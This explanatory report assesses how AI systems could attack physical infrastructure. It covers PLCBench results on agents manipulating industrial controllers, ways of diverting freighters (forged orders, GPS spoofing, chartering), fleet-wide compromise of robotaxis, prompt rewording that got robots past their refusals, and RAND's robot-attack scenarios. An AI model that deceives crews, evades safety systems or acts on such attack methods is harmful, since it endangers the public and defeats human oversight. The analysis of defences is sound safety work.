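An intruder who can send commands to a plant still has to know which ones matter. The commands usually go to a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a fixed program and sends orders to valves, pumps and heaters. The controller may store the setting for a pump under an unexplained number. Changing the value stored under the wrong number has no effect, and the controller's program may reverse a change to the right one.

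Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that AI models can help people plan attacks on the controllers that water utilities use. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out such an attack alone. The study paired each of four commercial controllers with each of four simulated processes, which ranged from a single tank to four linked ones. Each agent started with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process, a harmful objective and a limited set of readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values affected the process. Five models tried each of the 16 combinations three times, making 240 runs.

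| Point reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's network service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures came at the start, where agents could not communicate with the controller, or at the end, where they could not keep the process in the harmful state. Few runs failed in between, since 141 of the 142 that read data also wrote some. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers writable, so a plant that restricts changes would be harder to attack.

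GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models, reaching the full harmful state in 38 of its 48 runs. Among runs in which a model had changed a relevant value, GPT-5.5 reached that state in 38 of 40, and the other four models together did so in 37 of 97. GPT-5.5 had most of its difficulty communicating with unfamiliar equipment.

The linked tanks were the hardest process. An agent had to overfill one of the lower tanks while keeping the other about half full, even though water moving through the system affected both. Agents succeeded in 11 of the 33 runs in which they had changed a relevant value. In a separate comparison on three of the processes, more detailed readings raised the success rate from 44.2% to 64.0% in runs where agents had changed a relevant value. Detailed monitoring data helps a plant's engineers, but it also helps an intruder who already has permission to send commands.

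The agents learned by trial and error, which Stuxnet's developers could not do openly at Natanz. At a working plant, trial and error would make levels and temperatures jump, and an operator might notice, but PLCBench had no operators. The largest simulated process had four tanks, whereas a refinery has thousands of sensors and valves. The study shows that some current agents can work out a small process for themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they could work out a whole plant.

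### Defeating the safety system

None of these tests shows an AI system disabling a separate safety system like the one at the Saudi plant. The simulated processes in PLCBench had protective rules, but these ran inside the same controller the agent was altering. In the Booz Allen test, a model flagged a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, as critical to safety. It also found a method that might have given it control under the right conditions. So the model could recognise a safeguard and plan against it, but the test did not establish whether the method would work on an operating plant.

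PLCBench shows how an attack could cause harm without defeating the protection. In the heating process, the harmful state began above 130 °C, but emergency cooling started only above 135 °C. Agents kept the temperature above 130 °C for 30 seconds in 20 of the 36 runs in which they changed a relevant value. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that all 20 runs stayed below 135 °C.

In another process, the harmful state was a tank that was both very full and very hot. The protective program responded to the high level by adjusting the flow of liquid, but it did not adjust the heater. Agents reached the harmful state in 19 of 34 runs. Protection that checks one measurement at a time can miss a dangerous combination that an agent can find by experiment. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, where the consequences justify it, safety mechanisms should not depend on values that an intruder could change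 through the main controller.

If a plant's safety system is separate and covers the dangerous states, an AI system attacking the plant would risk triggering a shutdown, as the Triton intruders did even after apparently spending about three years inside the company's network. An attacker can reduce that risk by practising on identical equipment, but an AI system with only a network connection would have to buy the equipment or find someone to operate it. A failed attempt still stops production, which may be enough for an extortionist but not for an attacker who needs an explosion.

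### Causing damage that outlasts repair

Recent attacks on infrastructure have usually caused disruption lasting days at most. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In France, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak.

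Recovery can be quick when people can run the equipment by hand. In December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers manually and restored power within about six hours. They had a manual fallback, which is the ability to run or stop a machine by hand when its automation fails or an intruder takes it over. The outage would have lasted much longer if the attack had destroyed the equipment that the crews needed to switch back on.

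Commands alone can destroy heavy equipment. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator in a controlled test by sending it switching commands. A power company may wait two years or more for a new large transformer, so an attack that ruined several could leave a region short of electricity long after the company had removed the intruder from its network.

The published tests of AI systems barely cover this last stage. Booz Allen's models moved a robot arm under supervision. Zhou and colleagues used simulated plants to avoid breaking anything. Holding a simulated tank in a harmful state for 30 seconds does not show that an AI system could destroy a transformer, and they did not study equipment damage, effects across a whole plant or how operators would respond.

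Damage to one plant would rarely be a catastrophe, and the detailed knowledge of Natanz built into Stuxnet would have been useless against a refinery. An AI system could prepare attacks on many plants by running a copy of itself to study each one, for much less than a team of specialists would cost. In PLCBench, however, success depended heavily on the equipment. Agents read valid data from two of the controllers in 118 of 120 runs, but from the other two in only 24 of 120. At rates like these, an attack on many dissimilar plants would fail at some of them, and the first failures could alert operators at the others.

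Zhou and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models get better at working with unfamiliar equipment. It is already small for companies that use the same controllers, remote-access software and default passwords at every site, because a method that works at one plant will probably work at the others.

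## How could a freighter be diverted, and who could stop it?

A freighter's crew receives most of its orders by satellite email, often from companies whose staff they have never met. An AI system could therefore get a false order to a ship more easily than to a refinery's control room. But a freighter has about 20 to 25 people on board, and they can run most of its machinery by hand.

### Who decides where a ship goes?

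The owner of a freighter often has little say in where it sails. Many owners pay a management company to hire the crew and maintain the ship, then rent the ship to a charterer. Under a time charter, which lasts months or years, the charterer chooses the ports, within limits set by the contract. A voyage charter specifies the ports in advance. Traders sometimes sell oil while it is at sea, so an order to change port mid-voyage isn't suspicious in itself.

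One voyage can involve companies in several countries. American investigators boarded the supertanker *VL Prosperity* in August 2026 after signs of a cyberattack. According to gCaptain's *US Coast Guard and FBI Conduct Cyberattack Probes on Tankers* (2026), the ship's listed owner is a Liberian company, its manager is a South Korean company, and it was carrying nearly 2 million barrels of Saudi oil from Egypt. A maritime database gives no phone number or email address for the owner. A master who doubted an order on such a ship would probably have to check it with the manager or the charterer.

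Under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, owners and charterers may not stop the master (the ship's captain) from taking any decision that safety requires, including refusing a dangerous order. A junior officer usually draws up the passage plan, which sets out the courses from berth to berth, and the master approves it. The officers load the plan into an electronic chart, which shows the ship's satellite position on a map of the seabed and coast. An autopilot then holds a heading or, on some ships, follows the whole plotted track.

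A lever on the bridge sets the engine's speed through an electronic control system. If that system fails, engineers can run the engine from a panel beside it. The crew can also steer from the steering gear compartment at the stern, and SOLAS requires them to practise this at least every three months.

Near a port, a pilot with local knowledge boards and directs the ship's movements, although in most places the master keeps command and can overrule the pilot. The port assigns a berth and can refuse entry. Most large ships bound for the United States must give 96 hours' notice of arrival, so a diverted freighter would have to deal with officials before it could unload.

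An AI system could divert the ship by changing the order the master receives, the position the officers see, or the commands that reach the rudder and engine. If it changes the order, the crew willingly divert the ship themselves. A false position works only while the officers believe it. If the system sends false commands to the rudder or engine, the crew can switch the equipment off.

### If the company gives an AI system the route

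Shipping companies already buy software that recommends routes around storms, and the master decides whether to follow them. Suppose a company also lets an AI system choose the ports for the ships it charters. The company is building a data centre, and the system sends the freighter carrying the transformers to the port nearest the site. It doesn't need to forge a message or break into a computer, because it already has the authority to choose the port. The master checks that the harbour is deep enough and that the ship has enough fuel, then changes course. Because masters check mainly for danger, they can miss a dishonest order that is safe to carry out.

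The power company that bought the transformers would probably notice first, when the ship disappeared from its port's arrivals list. Tracking data would confirm the diversion. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio, and a separate satellite system normally reports their position every six hours to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has approved changes that would give coastal states these satellite reports for free. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the committee could adopt the changes in December.

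The company can reverse the diversion by withdrawing the AI system's permission to direct the ship and calling the ship's captain. The ship loses time and fuel, but the cargo stays aboard until cranes unload it.

### If the system breaks in

An intruder in the shipping company's office network could send a false sailing order from a genuine account. AI systems' skills are best documented for this part of a break-in, because they have already completed simulated attacks on office networks. The crew would have little reason to doubt the order, but ships normally report their position, speed and fuel to the company every day at noon. Staff who expected the ship elsewhere would notice within a day or so unless the intruder also altered the reports they read. The company and the ship's master could then resolve the discrepancy by telephone.

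To turn the rudder directly, an intruder has to get from the ship's business computers to the equipment that steers it. Owners should keep these on separate networks, but don't always do so. Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard* describes a container ship where the security company CyberOwl found remote-access malware on the business computers and a cargo system wrongly connected to the same network. The cargo system calculates how to distribute weight around the ship, which affects its stability. CyberOwl found no evidence that the intruder meant to tamper with this system, and the intruder would still have had to get past several barriers to cause physical harm.

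CyberOwl estimates that more than 60% of the malware it detects on ships gives an outsider remote access, and intruders often sell that access. An AI system could therefore buy access instead of breaking in itself. Holt also reports that the US Coast Guard recorded 42 cyber incidents across American maritime transport in 2025, up from 36 in 2024. The count includes ports as well as ships, and the increase is small enough that better reporting could explain it.

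#### The ferry *Fantastic*

In December 2025, French intelligence officers boarded the ferry *Fantastic* at Sète, on the Mediterranean coast, after Italian authorities warned that someone had infected its computers. The suspected malware was a remote access tool, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere. CNews' *Il aurait pu diriger le navire à distance* ("He could have steered the ship remotely", 2025) reports that prosecutors opened an inquiry into an organised attack on a data system in the interests of a foreign power. A judge charged a Latvian crew member and sent him to jail, and the police released a Bulgarian without charge. Italian police then arrested a second Latvian, according to The Maritime Executive's *Second Seafarer Arrested in Ferry Malware Case* (2025).

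The known consequences were much milder than the headline suggested. The ferry's operator, GNV, said it had found the tool on certain IT systems and neutralised it "without consequences". Talia, a journalist at the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that about 650 travellers waited for hours to board. The maritime authorities let the ferry sail after technical checks. TRT World's *Malware on ferry triggers espionage alarm in France* quotes the Latvian's lawyer, who expected the inquiry to show that the case was less worrying than it first seemed.

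None of these accounts includes evidence that the tool reached the rudder or the engines. A remote access tool controls the computer it runs on, and a computer used only to print passenger lists can't steer a ferry. The case is more useful as a warning about insiders, because according to Talia, the officers found two people on board with a device that carried the malware. An AI system with only a network connection would have to persuade or pay somebody to bring such a device on board.

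#### The tanker *VL Prosperity*

Iran's Mehr news agency made far more serious claims about *VL Prosperity*. According to gCaptain's *Authorities Investigating Cyber Breaches Aboard Two U.S.-Bound Ships* (2026), Mehr reported that an attack in the Strait of Gibraltar had cut the tanker's communications for 30 hours. Citing an unnamed crew member, it also said hackers had entered the engine-room systems, reduced the flow of cooling water and increased the engine's speed.

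American agencies have confirmed much less. The FBI said teams had boarded two ships on 21 and 24 August after indications that intruders had compromised the ships' networks. Loupia (2026), in *Le FBI et les garde-côtes inspectent deux navires après une cyberattaque présumée*, reports that investigators found malicious activity on the tanker *VL Prosperity* and were examining a possible Iranian connection, but had not officially blamed anyone. The Coast Guard said it had no reports of disrupted operations or danger to the crew. The tanker's manager said the Coast Guard had cleared the ship for normal operations. In September, the manager was still waiting for the final report.

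If the crew member's account is accurate, an intruder has already reached the engine controls of a loaded supertanker. The account is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous person through the news agency of a country under suspicion. After the reported intrusion at Gibraltar, the tanker crossed the Atlantic and anchored off Texas. Nobody has reported a change of course or attributed the intrusion to an AI system.

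A crew can override false commands by disconnecting the autopilot, steering by hand and running the engine from its local panel. But they must notice the commands in time, which is much harder if the intruder has also altered the readings on their screens.

### If the system deceives the crew

A forged order from outside is easier to spot than one sent from a hijacked account. The sender's address may be slightly wrong, or the new port may lie outside the area the charter allows. But an AI system can write in the charterer's usual style and imitate a familiar voice, so calling the number in the message doesn't verify the order. The master has to call a number already on file.

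An AI system could also deceive the crew through their instruments by spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates the signals of navigation satellites so that the ship's receiver calculates a false position. Jamming only drowns out the real signals with noise, and the receiver will usually raise an alarm.

In June 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin led by Todd Humphreys tested spoofing on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation. The team gradually replaced the real satellite signals with false ones from a transmitter on the upper deck. No alarm sounded. The display falsely showed the yacht drifting off course, so the crew changed the heading, which took the yacht off its true course. After several such corrections, the yacht was hundreds of metres from the track shown on the display.

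The crew made every turn, and the team never touched the autopilot or the rudder. Humphreys and his colleague Jahshan Bhatti later showed that this kind of deception can look like the effect of a slowly changing ocean current, which crews correct for all the time. But the crew had let the team bring its transmitter on board. An AI system with only a network connection would need someone to bring a transmitter close to the ship and keep it there. It could instead alter the position data inside the ship's network, but it would have to break in first.

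Armed forces jam navigation signals to defend themselves against drones, which also disrupts merchant ships, gCaptain notes. Most interference at sea is unrelated to stealing ships. On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, after its reported position had jumped around, and it stayed aground for weeks. The maritime data company Windward blamed interference.

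On 17 June 2025, the supertanker *Front Eagle* collided with another tanker, *Adalynn*, in the Gulf of Oman, and rescuers took 24 people off *Adalynn*. Signal interference was then affecting more than 900 ships a day in the region, and two days earlier *Front Eagle*'s tracking signal had placed it on land in Iran. But the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference may have contributed, but hundreds of other ships, whose officers still had radar and could look out of the window, sailed through it without colliding.

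The same checks limit what spoofing can do to a freighter. Near a coast, an officer can compare the satellite position with a radar measurement to a headland or with the depth under the keel. If they disagree, the officer can ignore the satellites and steer by compass and radar. In mid-ocean the officer has much less to compare, so a false position can go unnoticed for longer, but the ship is also less likely to hit anything. The freighter would eventually have to approach land to unload its cargo, and officers check their position most often near land.

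### If the system hires the ship

An AI system that chartered the freighter, perhaps through a front company, could choose its destination without deceiving the master about the order. The owner would still want to know who was paying, and banks and insurers run their own checks. The contract limits which waters the ship may enter and what it may carry, and the owner can usually take the ship back if the charterer stops paying.

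Hiring the freighter wouldn't give the system ownership of the transformers on board, which belong to a power company, so it would still have to steal them. If it hired an empty ship and bought its own transformers, the data centre would get its equipment and no one would lose any. Hiring a ship is also of little use for a deliberate collision, because the master would refuse an order to ram a bridge.

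Governments can stop a ship even when its master won't cooperate. At the end of May 2026, the French navy suspected the tanker *Tagor* of flying a false flag and asked to inspect it more than 400 nautical miles (about 740 km) west of Brittany. The master refused. According to Boursorama's *Pétrolier de la flotte fantôme russe arraisonné* (2026), the navy then took control of the tanker and diverted it to France, where it arrived two days after the request.

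*Tagor* was the fourth such tanker that France had intercepted at sea since September 2025, so the navy had experience and was looking for ships like it. A freighter with a valid flag is legally different because a foreign navy would normally need the flag state's consent to board it on the high seas. A flag state whose ship had been hijacked would have good reason to agree. Finding out that something was wrong might take longer than getting that consent.

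### What if nobody is on board?

Most of these defences depend on people who live on the ship. On a remotely operated ship, they may instead work in a remote operations centre, a control room on land connected to the ship by radio or satellite. A fully autonomous ship can choose its own course and speed. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, describes four degrees of autonomy:

1. The crew stay aboard, and software helps them make decisions.
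2. People elsewhere operate the ship, with seafarers still aboard.
3. People elsewhere operate the ship, with no one aboard.
4. The ship's own systems decide what to do.

Ships often mix these arrangements. A ship might avoid collisions automatically while a person on land chooses its route, and it might switch to another arrangement when it enters a harbour.

Few fully crewless or remotely operated merchant ships exist, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, designed to sail without a crew, entered service in 2022 with people aboard. Kei, a vice president at ABS, which inspects and certifies ships, sees the industry moving from the idea of fully unmanned ships towards supervised ones. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) expects autonomy to keep relying on people, whether on board or ashore.

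On a crewed freighter, an intruder has to deceive the officers or act faster than they can respond. The operators of a remote ship see only the data sent over its communications link. An intruder who controlled that link could send commands and also falsify the camera pictures and positions, as Stuxnet's developers did with the readings at Natanz. A captain on deck would see that the coast was on the wrong side, but an operator on land might have nothing else to check the pictures against.

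Cutting the communications link to a hijacked, remotely operated ship can protect it, if the ship can then make itself safe. This may not work on an autonomous ship, which can continue without the link. If an intruder had already changed the destination, the ship could sail on to the wrong port with nobody aboard to stop it.

#### What the master must be able to do

In May 2026, IMO adopted the first global rules for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, however much of the work software does. The master can be on land, but if anyone is on board, the master should be too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment.

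The master also has to approve the route. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked that it is correct. Under this rule, an AI system could propose the port near the data centre, but the proposal would not affect the rudder until a person accepted it. The master or another operator should also be able to override the navigation system immediately, using simple equipment that is independent of it.

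The Code also covers an attack on the remote operations centre. A separate mechanism should let people cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state, which its designers have chosen in advance as safe, until a secure centre reconnects or somebody takes control from elsewhere, possibly on board. The company should keep the ship's records for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct human and software decisions.

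These are good protections against a diverted freighter, but they have two weaknesses. A master on land, like one at sea, might approve a dishonest route because it is safe. An intruder might trigger the fallback state on purpose. The Code asks designers to ensure that a ship in this state does not endanger people, other ships or infrastructure, which is easier in open water than in a canal, where a stopped ship will block everyone behind it.

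The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as voluntary guidance, so in late 2026 it binds an owner only if a government has written it into its own law. It applies to cargo ships. Autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS and IMO's other binding rules. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO will begin planning a trial period for the Code in December 2026 and expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032.

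### How much harm can one ship do?

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. For a ship of 200,000 tonnes moving at 8 metres per second, about 15.5 knots, the calculation is:

E = ½ × 200,000,000 kg × (8 m/s)² = 6.4 billion joules, or 6.4 GJ

A tonne of TNT releases about 4.2 GJ, so the ship's kinetic energy equals that of about 1.5 tonnes of TNT. That is as much as a large bomb, but far too little to wreck a city. Burning one barrel of crude oil releases roughly the same amount of energy, and *VL Prosperity* was carrying nearly two million barrels.

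Oil in a tanker burns or spills instead of exploding all at once, but some cargoes do explode. In December 1917, the French ship *Mont-Blanc*, carrying almost 3,000 tonnes of explosives, collided with another ship at low speed in the harbour of Halifax, Canada. The collision started a fire, and about 20 minutes later the cargo exploded, releasing far more energy than the ships' movement had supplied. The explosion killed nearly 1,800 people and flattened much of the city's north end.

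Where a ship hits can matter as much as what it carries. On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes later. The loaded ship weighed about 110,000 tonnes and was moving at roughly 3.3 metres per second, so its kinetic energy was about 0.6 GJ, a tenth of the figure for the ship in the calculation. The bridge's collapse killed six road workers. The main shipping channel did not fully reopen for 11 weeks, and by late 2025 Maryland estimated that a new bridge would cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion.

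American accident investigators traced *Dali*'s first blackout to a loose wire, not an attack. Two pilots were on board. The crew briefly restored power but lost it again, and dropping an anchor did not stop the ship. The pilots' radio warning gave police just enough time to close the bridge to traffic, which probably saved many lives.

On 23 March 2021, the 400-metre container ship *Ever Given* ran into the bank of the Suez Canal in high winds, with two canal pilots aboard, and blocked the canal for six days. About 12% of world trade normally passed through the canal. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List estimated that the blockage held up $9.6 billion of goods a day, and more than 400 ships were left waiting. Most of the goods were delayed rather than lost, so the real loss was much smaller than the value of the cargo. Dredgers and tugs freed the ship, but Egypt kept it until July during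 a dispute over compensation.

Both accidents were expensive because so many people depended on one bridge or one waterway. A ship that lost power in mid-Atlantic could drift for hours at little cost to anyone but its owner.

### A detour, a theft and a collision

A detour of a few hours is the easiest of the three for an AI system to cause. A plausible order from the right account might be enough, and a company that already lets software choose routes might not notice until the next daily report. Six hours at 15 knots would take the freighter 90 nautical miles, or about 167 km, out of its way, and returning would take about as long again. Fuel and hire would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the bill could rise sharply if the ship missed its berth or the cargo spoiled. A short detour with a cargo of transformers, which keep well, would be only an inconvenience.

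Stealing the transformers takes much longer and exposes the system to many more people. The carrier normally releases cargo only to someone who presents a bill of lading (the document that entitles its holder to collect the goods) or an accepted substitute. A large power transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes, so the thief would also need a heavy crane, a special trailer and permission to use the roads. Customs officers, port staff and the crane operator would each have a chance to ask questions. The owner could have the cargo stopped at the gate, and a transformer that size would be hard to hide even after it left.

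A thief can steal an ordinary container without diverting the ship. From 2011, drug traffickers used hackers to break into the computers of companies at the port of Antwerp. The traffickers found the containers in which they had hidden drugs and sent drivers to collect them before the owners came. An AI system could do the computer work in such a scheme, but it would still need somebody to drive the lorry. Changing the delivery address once the transformers were ashore would be simpler than diverting the ship.

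A deliberate collision leaves the least time for anyone to intervene. IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop from full speed with the engine in reverse, which is 4.5 km for a 300-metre ship. On a crewed freighter, the system would have to control the rudder or mislead the officers during the last few minutes, when they would most likely be watching the obstacle ahead. A pilot would often be with them, and in some harbours tugs would be alongside.

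The crew of the *Dali* ran out of time even though nobody was steering the ship at the bridge. An intruder who cut a ship's power near a bridge might likewise cause a disaster without controlling the rudder. Momentum, wind and current would then determine the ship's path, and most ships that lose power near a bridge miss it. A collision of this kind is still more plausible than an intruder steering a crewed ship precisely into a chosen target. Deliberate ramming becomes more plausible if nobody is aboard, because operators on land can override the controls only while their commands still reach the ship.

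Some of the best protection against a collision doesn't depend on the ship's computers. An escort tug with its own crew can hold a ship that has lost its steering. Rock islands and concrete barriers around a bridge's piers can stop a ship or push it aside, whether an AI system, a criminal or a loose wire sent it off course. After Baltimore's Key Bridge collapsed, investigators calculated that its risk of collapse from a ship strike had been almost 30 times the accepted limit for a critical bridge. They urged the owners of 68 other American bridges to check whether their bridges exceeded that limit.

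## Could an AI system command a whole fleet of vehicles or robots at once?

An AI system would have to deceive or bypass the crew of every crewed freighter it diverted, but robotaxis have no crews, and a fleet's dispatch software already assigns each car's next destination. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time to help Waymo's cars when they get stuck. The fleet has roughly 2,500 cars, so there is about one worker for every 36 cars.

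An AI system that ran the dispatch software would command the fleet as part of its ordinary job. The harm it could do would depend on what else it could change in the cars and how quickly people could stop them.

### What the machines in a fleet share

Cars or robots of the same make usually run the same software, get updates through the same channel and depend on one company's servers. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how faults in such shared services can pass down through a robot's software to its motors. One fault or intrusion can then cause failures across the fleet.

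Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 cars has a 1% chance of stalling each hour. If the stalls are independent, the chance that all 100 cars stall in the same hour is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively never. Now suppose that no car can drive without a central server, and that the server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each hour. The whole fleet will stall about once every 14 months. Making each car more reliable would not prevent these fleet-wide stalls, but enabling the cars to drive safely without the server would.

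An intruder's power over a fleet depends on which connection it takes over. An intruder that controls dispatch can choose the vehicles' destinations. In September 2022, hackers sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same address in Moscow and caused a traffic jam, even though every taxi had a human driver. An intruder that controlled Waymo's remote help desk could suggest bad paths or leave cars waiting, but could not steer them.

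The update channel is more dangerous because it can replace the software that steers and brakes. Manufacturers usually sign updates with a secret digital key so that machines can reject software from anyone else. Many also try an update on a few machines first. An intruder would have to steal the key or alter an update before the company signed it. An AI system that already wrote and released the company's driving software might not have to break in.

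The same channel allows quick repairs. In May 2026, videos showed Waymo cars driving through construction zones on freeways, in one case knocking over cones with passengers aboard, and Waymo stopped using freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the cars were about to return in late July, after a six-week recall in which the company updated the cars' software.

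### Robotaxis that stalled together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

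Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. If 800 cars had each asked one question at the same moment and each answer had taken a minute, 70 workers would have needed about 12 minutes to clear the queue. Some stalled cars also blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, so staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order.

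The mobile network's failure was another cause, according to CBS News. Most of the cars that lost contact with Waymo pulled over and parked, but people reported 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. If he is right, a rule meant to keep people in control made the whole fleet depend on the mobile network.

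People took hours to deal with the stalled cars. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46, the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6. At 8:24, the chief executive told the mayor that, before 7, staff had cleared the places he had reported. Waymo later told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The company did not disclose how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

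A similar failure happened without a blackout in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, according to a traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said no one was injured, but some passengers were reportedly stuck for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so the failure may have stopped only about a tenth of it.

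*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's servers. The cars stopped where they were, some on ring roads, and several other vehicles hit them from behind. Neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed a cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). If that explanation is correct, the failure came partly from a safety measure. Stopping is reasonable when one car malfunctions on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when 100 cars do it on busy roads.

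Nobody has attributed either event to an attacker. The two events are good evidence that one cause can stop about 100 cars in a city, but they don't show that an intruder could steer those cars.

### Robots that strangers could control

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write an app so he could drive his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller. The app connected to DJI's servers. Sims reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that the servers gave Azdoufal access to about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries. He could steer them, look through their cameras and see floor plans of their owners' homes. The servers also exposed several thousand portable power stations.

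The servers checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but did not limit him to his own machine. DJI could therefore fix the fault on its servers without updating each vacuum (Business Standard, *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*, 2026), although the fix did not reach every server at once. DJI said that very few people had exploited the flaw, nearly all of them security researchers. The case shows that someone with an AI coding tool can gain control of thousands of machines without looking for a flaw. A vacuum cleaner could do little physical harm because it has no arms and cannot leave the house, but the loss of privacy was serious.

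Robots can also infect one another without a central server. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Unitree said within days that it had fixed most of the problems. Shutting down the maker's servers would not stop such an infection. Bluetooth's short range would slow its spread between cities, but not within a warehouse or laboratory with many robots.

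An attacker may not need a software flaw if the robot takes instructions in ordinary language. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes research at Oxford and in the United States that used only text prompts to make several AI-controlled robots act dangerously. The robots refused direct orders to hurt someone but complied when the researchers reworded them. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez gives no success rate, but a University of Pennsylvania team reported in 2024 that similar attacks on three AI-controlled robots often had a 100% success rate. Part of the weakness, according to Feng and colleagues, is that a filter for harmful language does not check whether the resulting movement is safe.

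The researchers manipulated individual robots, not a fleet. If 1,000 robots share a model, a prompt that works on one will probably work on many of the others. The attacker would still have to deliver the prompt to each robot, and the quickest way would be through the operator's servers.

### RAND's threat assessment

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives one of the most detailed accounts of how a fleet could become a weapon. Vermeer and colleagues consider the possible consequences of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Their main concern is robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run AGI on their own computers. Millions of such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from acting for an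 enemy. The researchers expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, but suggest restricting the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

Their table of threats becomes more severe from left to right:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Threats to leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General war |
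| Organised group | Threats to rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The table lists possible harms but not their probabilities. It also has no row for a misaligned AI system, although Vermeer and colleagues write that one could coordinate the same large attacks as a state. An AI system acting alone would start without a state's weapons or agents, so it doesn't fit easily in the top row.

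Their main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other driverless vehicles block the highways and keep emergency services away, while driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area and could be exposed to explosions, fire or toxic chemicals. The attack would also disrupt a third of American container shipping capacity and damage a significant part of the country's oil refining and distribution.

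### How realistic is the attack on the ports?

Blocking the highways is the most realistic part. Waymo already operates in Los Angeles, and the stalled cars in Wuhan and San Francisco obstructed traffic without anyone planning it. An attacker who could choose where the cars stopped could block traffic with fewer of them. The railway part is less realistic today, because the freight trains that serve the ports still have crews.

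Vermeer and colleagues support their concern about numbers with a worldwide count of mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, which far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff. A single attacker could use only a fraction of these machines, because access to DJI's vacuums gives no access to Waymo's cars, and a robot in Ohio can't reach Long Beach on one battery charge. The scenario doesn't specify how many robots the attack would take, so it is hard to tell whether there are enough near the ports.

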